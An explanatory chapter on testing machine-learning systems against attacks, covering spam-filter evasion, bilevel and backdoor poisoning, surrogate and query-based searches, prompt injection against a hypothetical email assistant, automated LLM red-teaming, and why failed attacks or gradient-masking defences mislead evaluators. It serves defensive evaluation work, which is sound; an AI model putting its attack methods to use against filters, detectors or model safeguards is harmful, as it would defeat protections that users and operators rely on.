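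One reason is that an attack that only just crosses the boundary is easy to stop. The email that gets past filter A with two changes scores −0.5. If the designer blocked everything above −1 instead of everything above zero, the filter would catch this email and the problem would appear to be solved, although the filter would also block some more legitimate mail. But a spammer who can make four changes reaches −2.0 and still gets through, and a test that stopped at the smallest successful change would have missed this attack.

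The extra margin also helps an attacker whose knowledge is imperfect. Suppose the spammer works out her changes on a surrogate whose scores are 1 point too low. An email that scores −0.5 on the surrogate scores 0.5 on the real filter, which catches it, but one that scores −2.0 scores −1.0 on the real filter and gets through. Biggio and Roli point to later work by Carlini and Wagner, who used higher-confidence attacks to break several defences against minimally changed images.

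Biggio and Roli also argue that a designer can learn only about an average level of attack from minimal changes. Suppose one filter lets an email through after 1 change and another email after 5, while a second filter lets both through after 3. The average is 3 in both cases, but against a spammer limited to two changes, the first filter misses one email and the second misses none. This objection applies more to reporting averages than to searching for minimal changes, because a designer who records the smallest successful change for every email can count how many fall within any limit. But those records don't show how far past the boundary an attacker could have gone, which matters when the threshold moves or the attacker works from a surrogate.

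### Poisoning as a two-level problem

In evasion the model stays the same while the attacker searches. A poisoner changes the training data, so every change she considers would produce a different model, and she has to judge each by the model that results. This gives an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

outer problem: choose *P′* from Φ(*P*) to maximise *L*(*V*, *w*⋆)

inner problem: *w*⋆ is the *w* that minimises the training loss on *T* and *P′* together

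*P* is the set of training samples the attacker controls, *P′* is her altered version of them, and *T* is the rest of the training data. The inner problem is ordinary training, in which the developer's algorithm finds the parameters *w*⋆ that best fit all the training data. *V* is a set of clean samples the attacker keeps to check her progress, and *L* measures how badly the trained model does on them. An attacker who wants specific errors labels the samples in *V* with the wrong answers she wants and minimises the loss instead of maximising it.

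A spam filter simple enough to train by hand illustrates the levels. It counts the suspicious words in an email and sets its threshold halfway between the average count for legitimate training emails and the average for spam. Four legitimate emails average 1 and four spam emails average 6, so the threshold is 3.5. The attacker can add one email labelled "legitimate", with up to 20 suspicious words. If it contains *c* of them, the legitimate average becomes (4 + *c*)/5 and the threshold becomes 3.4 + *c*/10. The spam emails in the attacker's checking set have counts of 4, 5, 6 and 8. Without the added email, the filter catches all four. With *c* = 10 the threshold is 4.4 and the filter misses one. With *c* = 20 it is 5.4 and the filter misses two, so the attacker uses all 20 words.

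This was quick because training the filter means taking two averages, and a formula gives the result for every possible *c*. Most models have no such formula, so the attacker has to retrain the model to see what a change does. If she improves 50 poisoned emails one at a time, with 30 small adjustments to each, she retrains it 1,500 times, which takes 25 hours at a minute each.

Gradients reduce the number of attempts but take a lot of memory and time to compute. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), describes the usual approach. At the end of training, the slope of the training loss is zero, since otherwise training could still improve the model. If the attacker alters a poisoned sample slightly, the slope is no longer zero, and the parameters have to shift to bring it back to zero. Calculating this shift requires inverting the Hessian, a table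 of how the slope for each parameter changes with every other parameter. The memory required grows with the square of the number of parameters, and the time grows with the cube. For a million parameters, which is few for a modern network, the table has a trillion entries.

Some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) cites an older proof that two-level problems are NP-hard even when the outer objective is linear and the inner one quadratic, which are about the simplest cases. No known method efficiently solves every instance of an NP-hard problem. The survey reports that the problem is also NP-hard for an attacker who can only flip labels. There are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose which 20 labels to flip out of 1,000.

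*The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) measures the computation needed to poison small linear classifiers. It compares gradient-based two-level attacks with a shortcut that never retrains the model. The shortcut builds poisoned samples that look like the most typical members of one class and gives them the label of another. In each test the poisoned samples made up 20 per cent of the training data.

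| Task | Classifier | Two-level attack | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling two handwritten digits apart, 400 clean training images | Support vector machine | 2 to 3 minutes | 11 seconds |
| The same | Logistic regression | 4 to 8 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Telling two kinds of colour photograph apart, 300 clean training images | Support vector machine | 40 seconds to 2 minutes | 6 to 7 seconds |
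| The same | Logistic regression | 1.8 to 4.9 hours | 7 to 9 seconds |

The slowest attack took nearly five hours against a model with about 3,000 parameters. The shortcut did comparable damage, and sometimes more when the classifier could fit its training data closely. In a two-dimensional illustration, however, it put its samples in quite a different place from the true optimum. Cinà and colleagues tested only linear classifiers and left nonlinear ones to future work, so the result doesn't show that the two-level problem is unnecessary in general.

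### Making poisoning affordable

Researchers who simulate poisoning of larger models mostly replace the exact problem with one that takes less computation. *Poison-splat* (2024), which describes an attack that increases the computation needed to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes, calls the exact solution intractable for many machine learning systems and lists some of the substitutes. An attacker can run only a few training steps after each change and assume that they indicate the direction of the full run. She can use back-gradient optimisation, which works backwards through the training procedure to estimate how each poisoned sample affected the result. Or she can avoid retraining by using a proxy model already trained on clean data.

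Other shortcuts exploit the fact that many developers download a network that turns images into features and train only a small classifier on top. An attacker who has the same network can make a poisoned image that looks like a dog to a person but has nearly the same features as the photograph she wants the model to get wrong. The classifier then tends to give that photograph the poisoned image's label. Cinà and colleagues warn in their survey that this approach, called feature collision, fails if the developer retrains the whole network, because the features change. Attacks closer to the two-level problem can survive full retraining. One alters the poisoned samples so that fitting them pushes the model's parameters in the direction the attacker wants. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), improved efficiency made possible the first targeted poisoning of a model trained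 from scratch on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs.

Small problems still allow more exact solutions. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) solves a version in which the attacker alters the recorded outcomes of real data points, within a total budget, to spoil a regression model. It reports averages over five instances with 100 training points each. The damage also appeared on test data that the attack had not used.

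An attacker can also plant a backdoor without optimising anything, by choosing a trigger and adding it to samples with the label or text she wants. Cinà and colleagues note that this needs less computation but may work less well and be easier to detect. Souly and colleagues made their 250 poisoned documents this way, and an attacker who optimised the documents might need fewer.

### Searching without a gradient

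Some models have no useful gradient. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, so a small change to the input usually has no effect on the output, but occasionally changes it abruptly. Other models have a gradient that the attacker can't calculate because she doesn't have the parameters.

In both cases, the attacker can train a smooth surrogate model to imitate the tree or the hidden network, then follow the surrogate's gradient. Biggio and Roli mention that a defence called distillation withstood direct gradient attacks but failed against attacks prepared on surrogates. The survey reports that poisoning attacks transfer better when the surrogate is about as complex as the target. A surrogate with a smoother objective can even lead to better attacks than the target's own objective, because the search is less likely to get stuck.

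An attacker without a surrogate can query the target and use the answers to guide her search. She needs fewer queries if the target returns scores, because they contain more information than bare decisions. Suppose a spammer knows the six words that matter to filter A but not their weights. If the filter returns scores, she sends the original email and six versions with one change each. From these seven scores she learns the effect of every change, so she makes the same choice as a spammer who knows the weights.

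The filter blocks all six single-change versions, so if she learns only whether each email arrived, she can't tell which change helped most. She then has to try the 15 pairs of changes, and only disguising "free" and inserting "meeting" gets through. In the worst case she sends 6 + 15 = 21 emails. Against filter B, no pair works and only one of the 20 sets of three changes does, so she may need 41 emails.

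This takes many more queries when inputs have many features. The digit images in the experiment by Biggio, Corona and colleagues have 784 pixels. Estimating one gradient by changing each pixel slightly takes 785 queries, and repeating this for the 500 steps in their illustration would take nearly 400,000. Query-based attacks therefore try to learn about many features at once from each answer, or keep a collection of promising inputs and vary those, as the genetic algorithms for sponge examples do.

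Queries are less useful to a poisoner. A spammer finds out within minutes whether her email arrived, but someone poisoning the hypothetical email assistant won't learn whether her samples worked until the monthly retraining. Cinà and colleagues noted in 2022 that most simulations of poisoning by attackers without full knowledge relied on surrogates and transfer.

### Searching over text

The general form also covers prompt injection against the email assistant. *S* is the attacker's emails, Φ(*S*) contains any wording of up to 20 of them, and the objective is the share of test runs in which the planted account number reaches her. The feasible set is so large that it is difficult to search. There is no ranking of words by weight to guide the search, and it cannot proceed in small steps because a point partway between two words does not correspond to a word.

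*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) lists gradient-based optimisation, evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning among the automated methods. A gradient-based search needs the parameters of the model or of a surrogate. It uses the gradient to estimate which replacements in the text would make the unwanted output more likely, then tests them, much as the PDF attack moved between whole keyword counts. An evolutionary search needs only the target's responses. It varies texts and keeps the most successful, as the genetic algorithms do with images.

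In reinforcement learning, another language model plays the attacker and learns from its successes. For each kind of misbehaviour, the attacking model in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) writes 16 attempts, and training compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group. In the simplest version, a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so if 4 of the 16 succeed, the average reward is 0.25. The successes are 0.75 above the average and the failures 0.25 below it, so training makes texts like the successful ones more likely. If all 16 fail, they all get the same reward and the attacker learns nothing, which is a practical reason to give partial credit for attempts that almost work.

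The same process can make the attacker repetitive. Successful attempts may be less varied than the full set of attempts, so a model that learns to imitate them produces a narrower range each time. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction* investigates this effect and considers whether large training updates contribute to it, among other explanations. A repetitive attacker is a problem for the designer because it may keep exploiting one weakness without trying the others.

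Human testers read the assistant's reply, guess why an attempt failed and try something unrelated. They are slower and more expensive than a program, and a second team will not repeat the first team's search exactly. Developers often collect the testers' successful prompts and reuse them as a fixed test set. *Learning to Attack and Defend* warns that a model trained to resist such a collection remains vulnerable to attackers who change their approach. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested defences for language models with gradient-based, reinforcement-learning and search-based attacks as well as human testers. A designer who can run several methods has reason to combine them, because one may easily find a text that another would never reach.

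Whatever the method, the designer should test the winning attack again on fresh runs. Suppose a search tries 100 emails 20 times each, and each email has a true success rate of 10 per cent. The best of the 100 will probably succeed in at least 6 of its 20 runs by luck alone, so the designer would record a success rate of at least 30 per cent. Cinà and colleagues criticise some studies of targeted poisoning for a related practice, measuring an attack on the same images used to optimise it. Such an attack may fail if the camera angle or the lighting changes.

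## What it means when a simulated attack fails

A simulated attack that gets spam past a filter shows that the filter has a weakness. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because either no attack within the stated limits would work or the search missed one that would. The second premise of the staged method is that optimisation finds attacks at least as damaging as real ones, so the strength of a failed attack as evidence of security depends on how well the search finds effective attacks.

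### Lower and upper bounds on the damage

For any feasible set there is a worst possible loss, which the designer usually doesn't know. Each attack she finds gives a lower bound on it. If her attacks get 40 of 100 malicious files past a detector, the worst possible loss is at least 40 files, but it could be as high as 100. To get an upper bound, she has to rule out attacks she never tried. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the resulting asymmetry, in which one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

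The two bounds are equal when the search is exact. In the previous section, only one of the 15 possible pairs of changes got the email past filter A. A designer who ranks the words by weight will find that pair, but one who tries 10 pairs at random has a one in three chance of missing it and wrongly recording the filter as secure against two changes.

Random testing is much less likely to find a successful attack when such attacks are rare. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker would deliberately look for an input that causes it.

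Biggio and Roli write that white-box tests give "empirical upper bounds" on the loss of performance. They add that testing at increasing attack strengths ensures that the loss will not exceed a certain amount while the attacker stays within a given limit. Both claims hold if the search finds the best attack, as ranking the words does for a linear filter, or if the designer can try every permitted change. Otherwise, the measured loss is a lower bound, however much the simulated attacker knows.

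A system that withstands a white-box attack may still be vulnerable to attackers who know less. For example, a designer who tested the distillation defence with only the direct gradient attack would have underestimated what a less informed attacker could do with a surrogate model.

### The PDF detector that seemed robust

Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, tested their malware detector on about 600,000 real files and tried to evade it. In a passage that Biggio and Roli quote, they report that their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025 per cent of the malicious files when the detector used a nonlinear classifier. They had no rigorous explanation for this, but guessed that the classifier transformed the features in a way that was mathematically hard to invert, so that an attacker could not work out what to change.

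Biggio and Roli reject this explanation. In their view, the attack was suited to linear classifiers and too simple for nonlinear ones. An attacker doesn't need to invert the transformation, because she can follow the gradient. Biggio, Corona and colleagues used the gradient to evade nonlinear classifiers, but on a detector with different features, so their experiment didn't directly retest the original result. Šrndić and Laskov later ran the gradient attack and found that PDF detectors with nonlinear classifiers were vulnerable after all. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks using PDF files, reports that gradient-based attacks completely evaded one detector made up of several such classifiers.

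The figure of 0.025 per cent was presumably correct for the attack that produced it, but it was a mistake to treat it as a property of the detector. Biggio, Corona and colleagues could have made a similar mistake about neural networks, which seemed much more robust than the other classifiers until the mimicry term allowed the stalled search to progress.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Researchers later proposed many defences for image classifiers that seemed to resist gradient attacks. Athalye and colleagues tested the nine accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They attacked each one within the limits its designers had stated. Seven relied on what the team calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence left the attacker without a useful gradient but didn't remove the adversarial examples.

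They found three ways in which this happened, and a way around each:

| Problem with the gradient | Typical cause | How the attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered: missing or wrong | A step such as rounding, or numerical instability | Use a smooth approximation of that step when calculating the gradient |
| Stochastic: different each time | Random changes to the input or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
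| Vanishing or exploding | A long chain of repeated calculations | Rewrite the problem so that the search avoids the chain |

Suppose a detector gives a malicious file the score 11 − 2*a*, where *a* is the amount the attacker has added to one feature, and flags scores above zero. As a defence, the detector then starts rounding *a* to the nearest whole number before calculating the score. A tiny increase in *a* no longer changes the score, so the gradient is zero and the attacker's search never starts. The attacker can keep the rounding when she calculates the score but ignore it when she calculates the gradient, which is then −2. With steps of 3, she moves from *a* = 0 to 3 and then to 6. The score falls from 11 to 5 to −1 and the file gets through, which shows that the rounding had blocked the search without making the detector catch this file.

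The new attacks reduced accuracy to between 0 and 9 per cent for six of the seven defences. These figures are for the defences alone, although some of the designers had combined theirs with adversarial training. The seventh defence kept an accuracy of 55 per cent. Athalye and colleagues say that the principle behind it offered no protection, but that imperfections in its implementation made the theoretically best attack fail.

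### Attacks designed for the defence

All nine defences had come with claims of robustness against attackers who knew about them. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues made adaptive attacks the centre of their 2019 advice on evaluation, and they consider tests against an attacker unaware of the defence to be of very limited use. Existing attacks with their default settings were developed against earlier defences, so there is a good chance that they will work poorly against a new one.

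The adaptive attacker doesn't have to know everything. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it through queries. A random shift chosen anew for each image meets both conditions, but a single random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the output they expected from the one they received.

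By 2020 nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 defences to see whether they were any better than earlier ones. They chose the 13 from three leading conferences to represent different strategies, and report that they did not pick them according to the results. They circumvented all 13, and most gave no additional robustness, since accuracy under attack fell to that of a baseline model. The designers of 12 defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply.

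The 13 attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues also found objective functions that did not properly represent a successful attack, and with such a function even a perfect search can fail.

For example, suppose a file gets through if its malware score is below 0 and a second score, for how unusual it looks, is below 1. The designer minimises the sum of the two:

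| | Malware score | Unusualness | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File P | −6 | 3 | −3 | Blocked as unusual |
| File Q | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Gets through |

The search correctly prefers P, which has the lower sum, so the designer records a failed attack even though Q would have succeeded. She should instead minimise the larger of the malware score and (unusualness − 1). This value is 2 for P and −0.5 for Q, and any file with a value below zero gets through.

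Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. They say the tests had not shown that the defences work, but they don't claim that the ideas behind them are worthless.

### Signs of a malfunctioning attack

A designer can't measure how far her search is from the optimum without knowing the optimum. She can check for results that a good search would not produce. The first five signs in this table come from Athalye and colleagues and the last three from Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*:

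| Sign | What is probably wrong |
|---|---|
| An attack with one step beats one with many | The longer search has got stuck |
| An attacker without the gradient beats one who has it | The gradient is misleading, since the better-informed attacker could have ignored it |
| Random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails | The search is missing solutions within its limits |
| A much larger limit brings no more successes | The search isn't using the extra freedom |
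| An attack with no limit fails on some inputs | The search is broken, since the attacker could submit a genuine picture of something else |
| The objective is still improving at the last step | The search stopped too early |
| The attack works on a stand-in but not on the full system | The stand-in lacks part of the defence |
| The search found a success, but the final result is a failure | The software discarded it |

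The last sign was common. Pintor and colleagues found that, in the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks, projected gradient descent returned the final point of the search even when an earlier point had succeeded. In one published evaluation, this discarded successful attacks on 23 per cent of the images.

They turned the signs into six automatic indicators and tested them on seven defences whose original evaluations were already known or suspected to be weak. For each defence they attacked 100 images, repaired the faults that the indicators revealed and attacked again:

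| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Accuracy under original attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Numerically unstable gradient | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, a network with abrupt internal switches | Noisy gradient, discarded successes | 67% | 9% |
| Random transformations of the input | Gradient differed between draws | 32% | 0% |
| A group of deliberately varied networks | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
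| A detector of adversarial examples | Gradients too small to move the search | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression of the input | Attack prepared on a model without the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Rejection of unfamiliar inputs | Search stopped early or got stuck in the "reject" class | 75% | 3% |

Pintor and colleagues also ran the indicators on two models whose evaluations they considered sound, one undefended and one adversarially trained, and no indicator flagged either evaluation. This matters because an indicator that flagged every evaluation would be useless, but two models are a small sample. Because the defences they chose had known problems, the experiment also shows only how well the indicators detect familiar faults.

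A stronger standard attack did not reliably solve the problem. Pintor and colleagues tried AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, with two common objectives. Against the detector of adversarial examples, it left accuracy at 3 per cent with one objective and 68 per cent with the other. A designer who used only the second objective would have thought the defence fairly strong.

Six further models, published at leading conferences, all showed the fifth sign, as attacks with no limit failed on some of the ten images used to check for it. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable but did not go on to break the models, so the reported accuracies might be right. Finding out would take a better attack. They also warn that showing none of the six signs doesn't prove that a model is robust, just as passing its tests doesn't prove that a program has no bugs.

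### Language models and the missing strong search

The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules).

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando and colleagues, 2026 conference version) argues that failed attacks on language models are even harder to interpret than failed attacks on image classifiers. With images, automatic searches consistently found worse cases than people did. With language models, according to the paper, people still find better attacks than the automatic methods. Text is hard to search over, and there is no formula for "harmful" to maximise, so researchers often maximise the chance that the reply begins with a phrase such as "Sure, I can help you with that". A model can begin that way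 and say nothing harmful, or give harmful help without the phrase, so this objective has the same defect as the sum in the PDF example.

The result of a simulated attack is also hard to measure. Researchers commonly ask a second language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, but Rando and colleagues point out that the judge may miss the same kinds of harmful replies as the defence. Suppose attacks produce 100 harmful replies, a filter blocks 90 of them, and the judge also misses the other ten. The recorded success rate is zero, although ten harmful replies got through. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat the test on the same system.

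These difficulties don't apply equally to every attack. For the hypothetical email assistant, the designer can use the planted account number to count successful attacks reliably, without a judge. But she still can't know whether a different email would have worked better.

### Certified robustness

Instead of searching for attacks, one can prove that none exists within a stated feasible set. A system has certified robustness on an input if such a proof covers that input. The spam example already contains such a proof. Ranking the words finds the lowest possible score, and filter B still gives the email a score of 1.0 after the best two changes, so no spammer limited to two changes can get that email through.

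For a neural network, one approach is to calculate the range each intermediate value could take under any change the attacker is permitted to make, and then use those ranges to calculate the range of the final score. Suppose a detector flags a file if its score, 1 − *p* − *q*, is above zero. Here *p* is the amount by which feature *a* exceeds feature *b*, and *q* is the amount by which *b* exceeds *a*; each is zero if there is no excess. If the attacker can set both features anywhere between 0 and 0.4, neither *p* nor *q* can exceed 0.4, so the score is at least 0.2 and the detector will always flag the file.

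If the features can go up to 0.6, the same calculation gives a lowest score of 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the proof fails. But *a* can't exceed *b* while *b* exceeds *a*, so one of *p* and *q* is always zero and the true lowest score is 0.4. No attack exists, and a more careful calculation would have shown this, though it would have taken more computation. A failed proof therefore leaves open whether a system is vulnerable, for much the same reason that a failed attack does.

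Attacks and proofs are most informative together. If attacks succeed on 40 of 100 files and proofs rule out successful attacks on 35 of the others, the worst possible loss is between 40 and 65 files. The designer can narrow that range by using a better attack or a tighter proof on the 25 undecided files.

Robustness proofs required a lot of computation and were limited in scope when Carlini and colleagues reviewed them in 2019. Most methods worked only on networks designed to be provable, and verifying an arbitrary network was often infeasible even at modest size. The best methods could certify some robustness on ImageNet classifiers, but only against small changes, while the best unproven defences often appeared to withstand changes orders of magnitude larger. The proofs also covered only the inputs tested, so a certificate for 1,000 photographs does not extend to a new one.

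More recent work has not removed these limits. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no defence yet satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness to the attacks that matter for deployed image-and-text systems. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences for language models, because researchers haven't been able to define the harm formally or limit what the attacker may write. A proof of robustness needs a stated set of inputs that the attacker may use.

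A proof also depends on choosing the right feasible set. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) mentions a "Shadow Attack" that broke certified defences. If a proof is correct, an attack can succeed only outside the conditions it covers, for instance with a change that is large by the chosen distance but hard for a person to notice. Moving the black and white stripes sideways by one pixel is such a change.

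### Before reporting a negative result

An evaluator who can't offer a proof can still make a failed attack worth reporting. Once she has settled the attacker model, she should attack the complete system, including any filter or preprocessing, using an objective designed for that system. Carlini and colleagues advise defence researchers to try as hard as they can to show that their own defence is ineffective.

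When a simulated attack fails, the tester should check that the attack works at all. One test is to run it on the same model without the defence, and on a defence that others have already broken. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the new defence is not evidence that the defence works. Removing the defence's components one at a time also helps show which of them is stopping the attack, and whether it does so by disabling the attack's search for an input that works.

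The evaluator should next check the search. Doubling the number of steps should bring no further successes. Raising the limit on how much an input may be changed should bring more, until the attack succeeds on every input. She should also try methods that fail for different reasons, since a second gradient method nearly identical to the first adds little. Examples are a search without gradients, an attack transferred from a surrogate model and at least 10,000 random changes to each input. If any of these weaker methods succeeds where the main attack failed, she has to repair the main attack before reporting any results.

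An evaluator who runs several attacks should combine their results input by input. Suppose that, in a set of 100 images, one attack fools a classifier on images 1 to 30 and another on images 21 to 50. Each has a success rate of 30 per cent, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on 50 per cent. Reporting only the success rate of the best single attack would understate the damage the evaluator has already found.

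Carlini and colleagues stress that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a completely ineffective defence could pass all of it. They therefore ask researchers to publish the code and the trained model, so that others can try attacks the evaluator didn't think of. Athalye and colleagues had to rebuild the ICLR defences before testing them, which took five times as long as the testing.

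The wording of the result should match the evidence. With the email assistant, a designer might run her best attack email 300 times without the account number leaking. An email with a true success rate of 1 per cent would fail 300 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time, so she can be fairly confident that this email's rate is below 1 per cent. She could report that the strongest email she found leaked nothing in 300 runs, along with her search methods and the number of attempts she made, but she could not extend the 1 per cent limit to emails in general, because others might succeed more often.

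## Measuring how performance falls as the attack grows stronger

A designer who measures the damage from a simulated attack at only one strength, such as two changed words per email, doesn't learn how much damage a spammer could do by changing three. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend repeating the measurement at increasing strengths and plotting performance against strength, which produces a security evaluation curve. The curve starts at zero strength, where performance is the result of the ordinary test.

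The curve can reverse a choice between two models. Suppose the designer trains a second version of the invented spam filter, with more even weights, and tests both filters on 100 spam emails with up to three changes to each:

| Words changed in each spam email | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam caught by the original filter | 97 | 88 | 31 | 9 |
| Spam caught by the filter with more even weights | 94 | 90 | 79 | 55 |

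On the ordinary test, the original filter is three emails ahead of the other. It is two behind with one change and 48 behind with two. A designer who tested only one change would have seen two similar filters and had no warning that the original collapses at two changes.

Biggio and Roli give the example of the iCub humanoid robot, whose vision system recognises 28 kinds of household object. They altered pictures to make the system mistake one object for another, and gradually raised the permitted L2 distance from the original. One version of the system had a simple defence that rejected pictures whose features were far from those of any training picture. The defence helped against small changes but caused a few more mistakes on unaltered pictures. It was useless against larger changes, because the features of an altered picture became indistinguishable from those of the object the attacker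 wanted, even though the picture still looked nothing like that object.

If the designer missed the best attack at some strength, true performance there is lower than measured. Such a miss is sometimes visible in the curve. If measured performance rises markedly with attack strength, the search for the best attack has probably failed somewhere, because an attacker with a higher limit can do everything that one with a lower limit can.

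### Building the data for each point

To calculate a point, the designer needs data like those the system would see under that attack. Biggio and colleagues build them from the mixture of attacked and untouched samples introduced earlier. The designer sets the class proportions and the attacked share of each class, and draws the attacked samples from a pool she creates by simulating the attack.

Suppose she wants 1,000 test emails, 40 per cent of them spam, with half of the spam attacked. For each email, a program first chooses the class, with probability 0.4 for spam. It then chooses whether the email is an attacked one, with probability 0.5 for spam and zero for legitimate mail. Finally, it copies a random email from the matching pool into the test set, so the same email can appear more than once. The test set will contain about 600 legitimate emails, 200 untouched spam emails and 200 attacked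 ones. For the next point on the curve, she makes a new pool of attacked emails at the next attack strength.

The share of samples attacked can matter as much as the strength of the attack. If spammers make two changes to only 10 per cent of their emails, the original filter catches 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 31 = 90.4 per cent of all spam, and the filter with more even weights catches 92.5 per cent. If they change every email this way, the filters catch 31 and 79 per cent respectively.

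For poisoning attacks, the designer may have to create samples one at a time instead of drawing them from a finished pool, because the best poisoned sample to add can depend on those already in the training data.

Biggio and colleagues tried the framework on three systems:

| | Spam filter | Fingerprint and face recognition | Network intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data the attacker changes | Test data | Test data | Training data |
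| Class proportions | Unchanged | Unchanged | Malicious share of the training data rises from zero to as much as half |
| Share of malicious samples manipulated | All | All | All |
| Source of the attack samples | The best word changes for each spam email | Scores copied from genuine users | Features copied from the test intrusions |

### Eight spam filters that looked alike

For the spam experiment, Biggio and colleagues took the first 20,000 emails by date from the public TREC 2007 collection. They trained eight filters on the earlier 10,000 and tested them on the later 10,000. Each filter combined one of two ways of training a linear classifier (a support vector machine or logistic regression) with a list of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words. The simulated spammer knew every weight and made the most damaging changes first.

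A stricter threshold makes a spam filter catch more spam but also block more legitimate mail. Biggio and colleagues therefore plotted the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail blocked, and measured performance as the area under the curve between 0 and 10 per cent of legitimate mail blocked. A perfect filter scores 0.1, and one that catches 90 per cent of spam throughout this range scores 0.09.

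The eight filters scored almost the same without an attack, so the ordinary test gave no good reason to prefer one. As the number of changed words increased, their scores fell at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every attack strength. Each filter's score reached zero after 30 to 50 changes per email, at which point all the spam got through. Moving the threshold would not have helped unless the designer was willing to block more than 10 per cent of legitimate mail.

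Several assumptions could make these figures misleading. The simulation assumed that the attacker knew every weight, which few spammers do. It also altered the lists of features rather than the emails, so nobody checked whether an email with 40 changes was still readable or could still sell anything. Finally, it treated disguising a word and inserting one as equal changes, although a spammer can add harmless words at the bottom of an email more easily than she can disguise the words that make the offer. A separate limit for each kind of change might have produced a different ranking of the filters.

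### Fingerprints, faces and perfect fakes

The biometric system checks a person's claimed identity by comparing a fingerprint and a face with stored records. Biggio and colleagues let the impostor fake only one of these traits, to test the belief that systems combining two are harder to fool because an impostor would seem to need to fake both.

The experiment used similarity scores from 517 people. Comparing each person with their own record and with the other 516 gives 517 genuine pairs of scores and 266,772 impostor pairs. The system was trained on 80 per cent of these and tested on the rest. With its threshold set to accept 90 per cent of genuine users, it accepted about 1 impostor in 1,000 in the ordinary test. It accepted 1 in 10 impostors who had a perfect fake of the face, and about 7 in 10 who had a perfect fake of the fingerprint.

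This is partly because a very good match on one trait can outweigh a bad match on the other. For each score, the system estimates how much more common that score is among genuine users than among impostors, and it multiplies the two ratios. Suppose a faked fingerprint produces a score that is 10,000 times as common among genuine users, while the impostor's own face produces one that is 100 times as common among impostors. The product is 10,000 × 1/100 = 100, which still strongly favours the impostor.

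Biggio and colleagues simulated the attack by replacing the impostor's score with that of a randomly chosen genuine user, without making any fakes. This assumes that a fake matches as well as the real finger or face, which they acknowledge may be too pessimistic. The pessimism concerns the impostor's capability rather than her knowledge, since she didn't need to know how the system combined the scores.

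The experiment also has only two attack strengths, no fake and a perfect fake. A designer could simulate strengths in between by moving the impostor's score part of the way towards a genuine user's, for example from 0.2 to 0.5 when a genuine user would score 0.8. This would show how good a fake has to be before the system starts to fail, but the designer would still have to make actual fakes to find out whether anyone can reach that quality.

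### Poisoning an intrusion detector

The network intrusion detector learns what normal traffic looks like from packets collected on the network, and raises an alarm when a packet looks different. An attacker can send her own packets during this collection. The detector describes each packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in it. If the attacker shuffles the bytes of a malicious packet, these counts stay the same but the packet no longer does any harm. It can then enter the training data without causing an incident that would make the operators discard the data.

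Biggio and colleagues started with 20,000 normal packets from one day and added up to 20,000 poisoned ones. They tested the detector on 20,000 normal packets from the next day and 205 intrusions. The designer had to choose γ, a parameter that controls how quickly a training packet's influence fades with distance. On clean data, γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than γ = 0.01. Once about 1 per cent of the training data was poisoned (about 200 packets), it performed worse, and its performance kept falling as the poisoned share grew. With γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until the poisoned share passed 30 per cent, which took more than 8,500 packets.

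With the higher γ, the detector's model of normal traffic has a peak around every training packet, including the poisoned ones, and the later intrusions fall on those peaks. The lower γ produces a smoother function that stays low in the region where the poisoned packets lie. Biggio and colleagues recommend the lower value unless the designer thinks it unrealistic for an attacker to contribute more than 1 per cent of the training data.

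The simulated attacker had a large advantage, because the poisoned packets had exactly the same features as the intrusions in the test. A real attacker would have it only if she chose her intrusions before the detector collected its training data and then used them unchanged. The simulation also copied the features directly, without building any packets. Biggio and colleagues say that empirical results from their method depend on the data, so the 1 and 30 per cent figures may not apply to another network.

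### A research assistant attacked 2,310 times

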